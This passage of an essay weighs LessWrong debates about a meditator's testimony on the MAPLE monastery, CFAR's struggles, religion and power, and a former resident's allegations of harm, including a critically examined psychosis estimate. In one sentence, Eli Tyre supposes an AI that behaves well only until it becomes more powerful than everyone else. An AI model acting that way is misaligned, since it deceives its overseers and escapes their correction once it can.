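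A sharper dispute over whether to trust her word began under a written dialogue she had with Pace about gossip. Unreal said that she had orders of magnitude more relevant evidence about MAPLE than her critics did, and more than most of its current and former residents. She said she also had years of feedback on how well she could discern the truth. But she saw little point in sharing any of this, because people took whatever she said as support for what they already believed, or as a sign that she had been brainwashed. They then took her less seriously, which made her even less willing to share.

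Oliver Habryka, another LessWrong commenter, asked what she wanted him to do. He had worried before that certain people or their organisations would do something reckless, and if he had accepted their assurances, he would have been wrong in every case he knew about. Because people almost never respond to such a worry by agreeing that they might well do something reckless, their assurances couldn't help him tell the good cases from the bad.

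His argument is an application of Bayes' rule, the formula for getting from a prior to a posterior. In its odds form, it is:

*new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)*

Suppose 95 per cent of people selling good cars say the car runs well, and so do 95 per cent of people selling bad ones. The ratio is 1, so a buyer learns nothing from hearing it. Now suppose 80 per cent of good cars come with a full service record, but only 20 per cent of bad ones do. The ratio is 4, so a buyer who thought a car equally likely to be good or bad should, after seeing a full record, consider it four times as likely to be good as bad.

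Unreal replied that she had never asked Habryka to take her at her word. She also doubted that assurances were as useless as he claimed, because people don't judge honesty by literal words alone. If two people both said they were fine, she expected he could learn something about which one to believe. She described herself as frank and skilled at introspection, and said she would reveal plenty about her motives, including unflattering ones.

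Habryka is right about bare assurances, but his track record is weaker evidence than it sounds, because he may mostly remember the cases that ended badly. To learn how reliable such assurances are, he would also have to count the people he worried about who said they were fine and were right. Unreal is right that details and manner can be informative. When she volunteers something embarrassing, as she did after misreading Pace, readers have some reason to believe she is frank. Her saying that she is frank gives them much less reason, because a less frank person might say the same.

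Probability theory also supports her complaint about readers who turn everything against her. If hearing her defend MAPLE would make someone more suspicious, then hearing her criticise it, or say nothing, should make them less suspicious. Otherwise they could become more suspicious before she spoke. Habryka seemed to accept this. He said he would change his mind if she told him about everyday life there, but he couldn't predict in which direction, because if he could, he would already have changed it. He didn't expect her to lie about facts that others could verify, but he did expect her to be selective. Former residents' accounts could help fill in what she left out.

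Unreal did not want to argue the point further. She apologised for the tension and said she had hoped for something closer to reconciliation.

### Trying it and seeing

People who practise Circling or meditation often tell sceptics to try it for themselves. Vaniver, who wrote a post defending Circling as a relative of rationality, conceded that this answer isn't good enough because it doesn't distinguish something useful from "a contagious mind-virus". Vaniver instead argued that people in a circle say authentically what is happening for them and see what follows, much as scientists run experiments without knowing the results in advance.

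Said Achmiz, a persistent sceptic of such practices, was among the readers who questioned this. Building on his comments, another reader asked what authentic behaviour consists of, why it is worth whatever people might lose by it, and why anyone should think Circling involves it. Vaniver agreed that "authentic" was being used mostly to express approval, and defined it roughly as people's outward appearance matching what they feel. Vaniver later admitted to not delivering the fuller explanations promised in the post.

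Achmiz had also asked people in the kensho discussion to name observable benefits, and by Claybrough's account they mostly didn't. A sceptic of Circling complained more generally that people hear that a practice produces some skill, think of reasons why it might, and adopt it without checking whether its practitioners have the skill.

One person who replied had spent about 1,000 hours on Circling retreats. They listed several reasons to be interested, including decent feedback and the good opinion of people they respected, but admitted these were much weaker than a large result outsiders could verify. They had learned a few skills they could have learned faster by other means. They also thought Circling had done them some psychological damage that took six months to repair.

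A commenter on Unreal's Circling post came closer to what the sceptics wanted. The commenter said that within about three months of starting, the share of emotionally charged conflicts they managed to resolve over text rose from under 1 per cent to between 80 and 90 per cent. These are the commenter's own estimates, but a friend could check them by reading the messages.

Unreal's training takes years, while circling takes an evening. Someone in the kensho discussion pointed out that a lifelong meditation habit takes time people could spend on something else. The training may also change how people judge its results. People who have come to see their old standards as delusion will not use them to decide whether the years were well spent, and those who found the training useless may have left long before. A reader asked whether people should be able to infer from her essay, or from their own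 lives, that no worldview can always give the best answer. Unreal replied, "Not unless they are Awakened," and added that she was writing for people not yet on a spiritual path.

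## What she and others observed at CFAR, in religions and at the monastery

Unreal's claims about institutions are easier to check than her claims about wisdom, because other people were there too. Her fullest account of CFAR is a 2022 comment on Anna Salamon's post about its limited progress. Unreal worried that an inexperienced reader would conclude that CFAR just wasn't very good, so she described how hard its task had been.

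### What held CFAR back

Unreal writes that CFAR's mission in her time was to find and train people who could respond effectively to threats to human survival, especially from AI. Perhaps few people already had the right qualities, and nobody knew for certain what those qualities were. She was also inclined to think the training might take ten years to work. If so, staff who looked for earlier signs of progress could easily be misled by students who only seemed to be improving, and then make the training worse.

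By that estimate, nobody could have judged the workshop Unreal attended in January 2015 until 2025. She may be right about the delay, but supporters of any training programme can always use the same argument to dismiss a disappointing result as premature.

Selecting students was awkward too. CFAR couldn't train everyone, and many applicants had based their self-worth on their intelligence since childhood. They thought they had finally found their people, then learned that they weren't suited to the work. One commenter suggested entering such people in competitions they would certainly lose, to show them that life goes on after losing, and wondered whether the Bay Area was an unusually hard place to attempt any of this.

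Unreal's last explanation was egregores. Another commenter, who gave Microsoft, feminism and America as examples, described how egregores "fight back" when a group decides that academia is a wasteful trap. Supporters of academia start to avoid the group, and opponents of academia start to treat it as an ally. Either response can pull the group away from its original goal.

Unreal named three egregores: the global economy, one that feeds on class division, and a religion that grants power. She thinks a newer form of this religion is "scientism", which she distinguishes from real science and describes as a priesthood with privileged access to journals. She says all three benefit when people feel powerless, worthless or apathetic, and that CFAR had to start undoing these feelings before it could talk to most people about AI. She thinks one or more egregores badly damaged CFAR, partly because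 of CFAR's own cowardice, but she declined to say how.

Without those details, her explanation is hard to test. She also says that people who unconsciously buy into an egregore often become more successful by its standards, such as by getting rich or respected. So if CFAR had become rich and influential, she could have attributed that to an egregore too. The commenter's remark about the Bay Area is more useful, because somebody could run the same workshops in another city and compare the results.

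Salamon agreed that the point about egregores seemed important, but wished she had concepts for it that were more obviously real. She added that she too had been describing background conditions, not the weaknesses of particular people, and Unreal accepted that a careful reader would have understood this. Salamon's explanations included the difficulty of telling which techniques work and the fact that many fields reward social manipulation more than rationality.

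In *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles*, Salamon describes a mechanism that is easier to observe. Some months into a job as a maths tutor, she realised she had been unconsciously learning how to get students to act as if her explanations made sense, which hid from her what they hadn't understood. She thinks CFAR sometimes did something similar by disabling parts of people's "epistemic immune system", the habits that protect them from nonsense and rash decisions. For example, participants who used to reject anything that felt "yucky" learned to question the feeling, and then sometimes ignored it. Others came to see most of their goals only as means to a single supreme goal.

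Salamon thinks many of these changes also have advantages, but that people easily underestimate the harm they do. This harm could be measured, unlike the damage from egregores. CFAR could show participants a mix of sound and dubious claims before and after a workshop, and check whether they had become worse at telling which were sound.

### Feeling persecuted

Unreal argued that the egregore of class division wants everyone to feel persecuted, and that because many rationalists do feel persecuted, they haven't seen through it. A commenter pointed out that this doesn't follow, because the egregore might make people feel persecuted by causing others to persecute them. The commenter also wasn't sure what "seeing through" an egregore achieves, since someone who sees through capitalism still needs a job.

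Unreal replied that by feeling persecuted she meant feeling helpless, as if the universe were against one's group and nothing could be done. People can recognise that they have fewer rights than others without feeling this way. The commenter answered that her original claim about rationalists sounded plausible in the ordinary sense of the words, but much less so in hers.

The commenter was right. The new definition improves the inference, since a person can be persecuted without feeling helpless. But it requires evidence that many rationalists feel helpless, and Unreal gave none. She said she could have worded the argument more carefully and that the commenter was reading a lot into "so".

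### Looking elsewhere for missing skills

Unreal thinks that rationality training lacks teaching on desire and should send people elsewhere for it. CFAR had already looked outside its own culture to fill a different gap, after its staff noticed that many promising people around them were bad at sensing what the person they were talking to felt. In a separate LessWrong discussion, a staff member said that people who want to improve a culture should explore its blind spots, and that this will often look unlike what the culture normally does.

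The staff member thought this mattered for research because early hunches, such as those about which question to pursue, are often hard to put into words. A colleague who picks up some of the excitement behind a hunch may find it easier to learn what prompted it. CFAR therefore tried Circling, whose practitioners seemed to specialise in this skill. The staff member admitted that CFAR had also employed a few people who seemed to like Circling for its own sake and sometimes discussed it in ways that were bad for clear thinking.

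Another defender said that Circling, unlike most forms of energy healing, corrects people's guesses about what others feel. A critic doubted that these corrections are reliable, or that the skill would carry over to other settings. The staff member had found it helpful when working with other researchers, but had no time to pursue the critic's request for data or case studies.

One reader was happy for CFAR to explore "enlightenment", chakras and Circling, provided that it eventually came back with explicit ideas that others could build on. The reader guessed that this should take no more than about five years. That limit is compatible with Unreal's ten years, because CFAR could explain its methods after five years and judge its students after ten. Requiring explicit ideas would also be sensible for anyone who sends students elsewhere to learn about desire, since otherwise nobody could tell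 whether the outside teachers knew what they were doing.

### Religion and power

A reader argued to Unreal that if religions freed people to see universal moral truths, they should have shown higher moral standards at their founding, before they decayed. The reader concluded that either modern humanitarian values are wrong or the decay was almost instant. Unreal replied that she thinks religions, which have taught people about desire for thousands of years, have a stronger ethical basis than the modern institutions that built nuclear weapons and now pursue AGI, meaning AI at least as capable as people in every area.

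Unreal replied that religious institutions do less violence and less damage to the planet than secular governments such as that of the United States. To illustrate their attitude to AI, she mentioned a company that had offered spiritual teachers AI versions of themselves. The teachers weren't interested, and the company had to switch to making sales bots. She acknowledged the crusades, the jihads, hatred of gay people and the control of women's bodies, and suggested that corruption entered the Church because of the Black Death. But someone pointed out in reply that Charlemagne was already converting the Saxons by force, with the papacy's blessing, in the late 8th century, more than 500 years before the plague.

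She also said that religions have old systems that are relatively good at rooting out their own members' wrongdoing. The Catholic Church's record on child abuse is strong evidence against this, because bishops in several countries moved abusive priests to new parishes for decades. It is also hard to separate religious institutions from modern ones when assigning blame, since the United States was mostly Christian when it built the first nuclear weapons.

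Eli Tyre agreed that religions mostly don't threaten human survival, and that contributing to such a threat could outweigh all the good a person or institution does. But he thought religions pose little such threat mainly because they are bad at organising intellectual work, and he objected to calling an institution more ethical because it is too weak to do much harm. He said a weak man who would start bullying people as soon as he got stronger is not ethical now, and neither is a church that would do more harm if it commanded armies, or an AI that behaves well only until it is more powerful than everyone else.

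His reason was that he wants to know which institutions are ethical so that he can learn from them and defer to them. A weak institution can't teach him how to use power well, and if people defer to it, it loses the weakness that kept it harmless. Unreal could still say that a world run by such institutions would be safer, but that would be a reason to keep them weak rather than to trust their moral judgement.

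Tyre asks how much harm an institution would do in other circumstances, for example if a small church had an army. Nobody can test this directly, but outsiders can look at how the institution treats people already in its power, such as its students and critics.

### Training under a teacher

Intensive meditation gives teachers unusual power over their students. Unreal still advises people to train only under a teacher or in a monastery, such as MAPLE, because she thinks dropping all views alone is dangerous. In her 2022 comment, she also wrote that because of her own training there, she seemed saner about threats to human survival and no longer needed much hope to want to help.

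A beginner who follows this advice has to choose a teacher before knowing much about what they teach. A practitioner commenting on *Briefly on MAPLE, and the broader community* explained that Zen's traditional answer is "dharma transmission", in which an established teacher recognises a new teacher's awakening. Zen teachers normally receive it, but as far as the practitioner knew, Soryu Forall, MAPLE's head teacher, had only some permission to teach. The practitioner granted that teachers with transmission also do wrong, but saw transmission as a reason for initial trust. The post's author, herschel, thought transmission hardly mattered to people outside the tradition, since each teacher has to earn trust independently.

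Herschel lived at MAPLE for two years from 2019 and returned for six months in 2022. The 2025 post describes MAPLE's aim as producing saints who can grasp threats to human survival, and argues that critics should take this aim into account. Monasteries in many traditions use sleep deprivation, intensive indoctrination and strong social pressure, and herschel thinks a few of their members become people whose virtue outsiders can recognise. One reader replied that people may admire monks only because religion has shaped their idea of virtue.

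But herschel doesn't think MAPLE's approach is working. It has produced few people of this kind, and it seems to herschel that nearly all members suffer at least some trauma there. Herschel adds that most arrive already traumatised and probably leave about as badly off as before, or a bit better, and that MAPLE is fairly careful to get informed consent. Herschel also complains that dissenting ideas are very hard to hold at MAPLE, where people often present a view as something everybody already agrees on because virtuous people obviously would.

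In 2026 another former resident published a long open letter making much more serious allegations. The author had left MAPLE in September 2023, after about three and a half years there, with a group that included the executive director. According to the letter, residents treated their distrust of Forall as a delusion to purify through meditation. The author did this too, turning to the breath whenever distrust arose. Some people regained their trust this way, but rarely because anyone had answered their concerns.

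If that is accurate, the students' trust was weak evidence about their teacher, because someone who meditates until distrust fades may feel the same relief whether the teacher is good or bad. The author also alleges that residents learned not to trust their own minds, bodies or existing beliefs, while Forall's judgement remained the standard of what was clear. But a student who doubts their own perception should also doubt their impression that the teacher is wise.

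The author describes other conditions that would make it even harder to judge a teacher. Residents slept about six hours a night, and about five on retreats. Some went on solitary retreats of one to three months, during which they spoke only to Forall. At Forall's request, a resident interviewed 11 former trainees in 2022 and reported both benefits and serious harms. The author says that Forall never replied and later remarked that the report "lacked clarity".

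The author is nevertheless grateful for much of the training, and credits it with lasting friendships, freedom from past addictions and profound spiritual experiences. They call going to MAPLE the best decision they ever made, and leaving it the second best. Many residents became less anxious and more focused.

### MAPLE's replies and the disputed details

In December 2021 a former trainee at Oak, MAPLE's California branch, published a letter alleging serious misconduct there and saying that leaders had handled it poorly. MAPLE released answers, and a comment giving its side said that the organisation had acted relatively quickly. It had closed Oak about a year earlier, removed the director from power and planned much closer oversight if the branch reopened. A critic wanted an outside investigation, and said that the person running the internal one had financial and family ties to those involved.

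MAPLE also published an official response to the 2026 letter, and people who knew the monastery disputed some of the details on LessWrong. Shinzen Young, a meditation teacher who had worked closely with Forall, had asked for changes at MAPLE, including less talk to trainees about the collapse of society. One dispute was about how Forall responded. The letter's author says Forall attacked Young's integrity in front of the residents. Another person at that meeting remembered Forall welcoming the concrete suggestions and asking residents to consider them, after which MAPLE adopted some. The author replied that Forall's request had been largely rhetorical. The other attendee also mentioned a recording of the meeting, which could settle much of the disagreement.

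Herschel thought the letter's factual claims were broadly true, though herschel hadn't known many of the details and found the tone sometimes misleading. Herschel objected more to the letter's use of theories about cults to analyse MAPLE, because those theories would condemn MAPLE's methods even if the methods were justified. Someone replied that almost any group's behaviour looks reasonable from within its own assumptions. Another reader compared MAPLE to an army, which people sometimes join because they want it to change them, and suggested asking whether MAPLE changes people in ways they would want.

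Ben Pace and Oliver Habryka, who had both argued with Unreal, helped pay the living costs of the letter's author during months of full-time work on it, and Pace read many drafts. Tyre made a smaller donation. The author says that none of them guided the letter's conclusions, which came before their support. Pace and Habryka can't serve as independent witnesses to the allegations because they helped fund the letter, though their funding doesn't make the allegations false. The allegations concern MAPLE and its head teacher, and aren't evidence about Unreal's own conduct or reasoning.

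### How many people came to harm

The letter gives a rate of psychosis, a loss of contact with reality, of about 14 per cent among residents. The author knew five of about 35 residents who they believe had some form of psychosis during or after their training, two of whom needed involuntary hospital treatment. The author compares this rate with a lifetime rate of about 3 per cent among US adults.

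The author based this count on personal knowledge, not a survey, and acknowledges that others would dispute some of the cases. The author also expects that there were cases they never heard about, which would make the true number higher.

The 35 is even less certain. The author gives it as the number of residents over three and a half years, but elsewhere as roughly the most who lived there at any one time. Residents came and went, so many more people may have trained there. Five cases would be 5 per cent of 100 people, or 2.5 per cent of 200. The cases also span about five years, not just the three and a half over which the author counted residents.

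Even the lowest of these figures could be worrying, because it covers a few years while the 3 per cent figure covers a lifetime. But psychosis often begins in early adulthood, and most residents were in their twenties and thirties. Some may have been unusually vulnerable when they arrived. A proper study would list everyone who trained at MAPLE for, say, a month or more, have clinicians assess them, and compare them with similar people who trained elsewhere.

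It would also need to include people who meditate intensively alone, since Unreal's advice assumes they are in more danger. She may be right, but her advice doesn't help a student tell a good teacher from a bad one. The letter's author felt destabilised after solitary retreats of 39 and 77 days at MAPLE. They have since completed a 90-day retreat in another community, under a different teacher, without feeling destabilised in that way. The later retreat may have been easier because the author was more experienced by then, or because the teacher was better.
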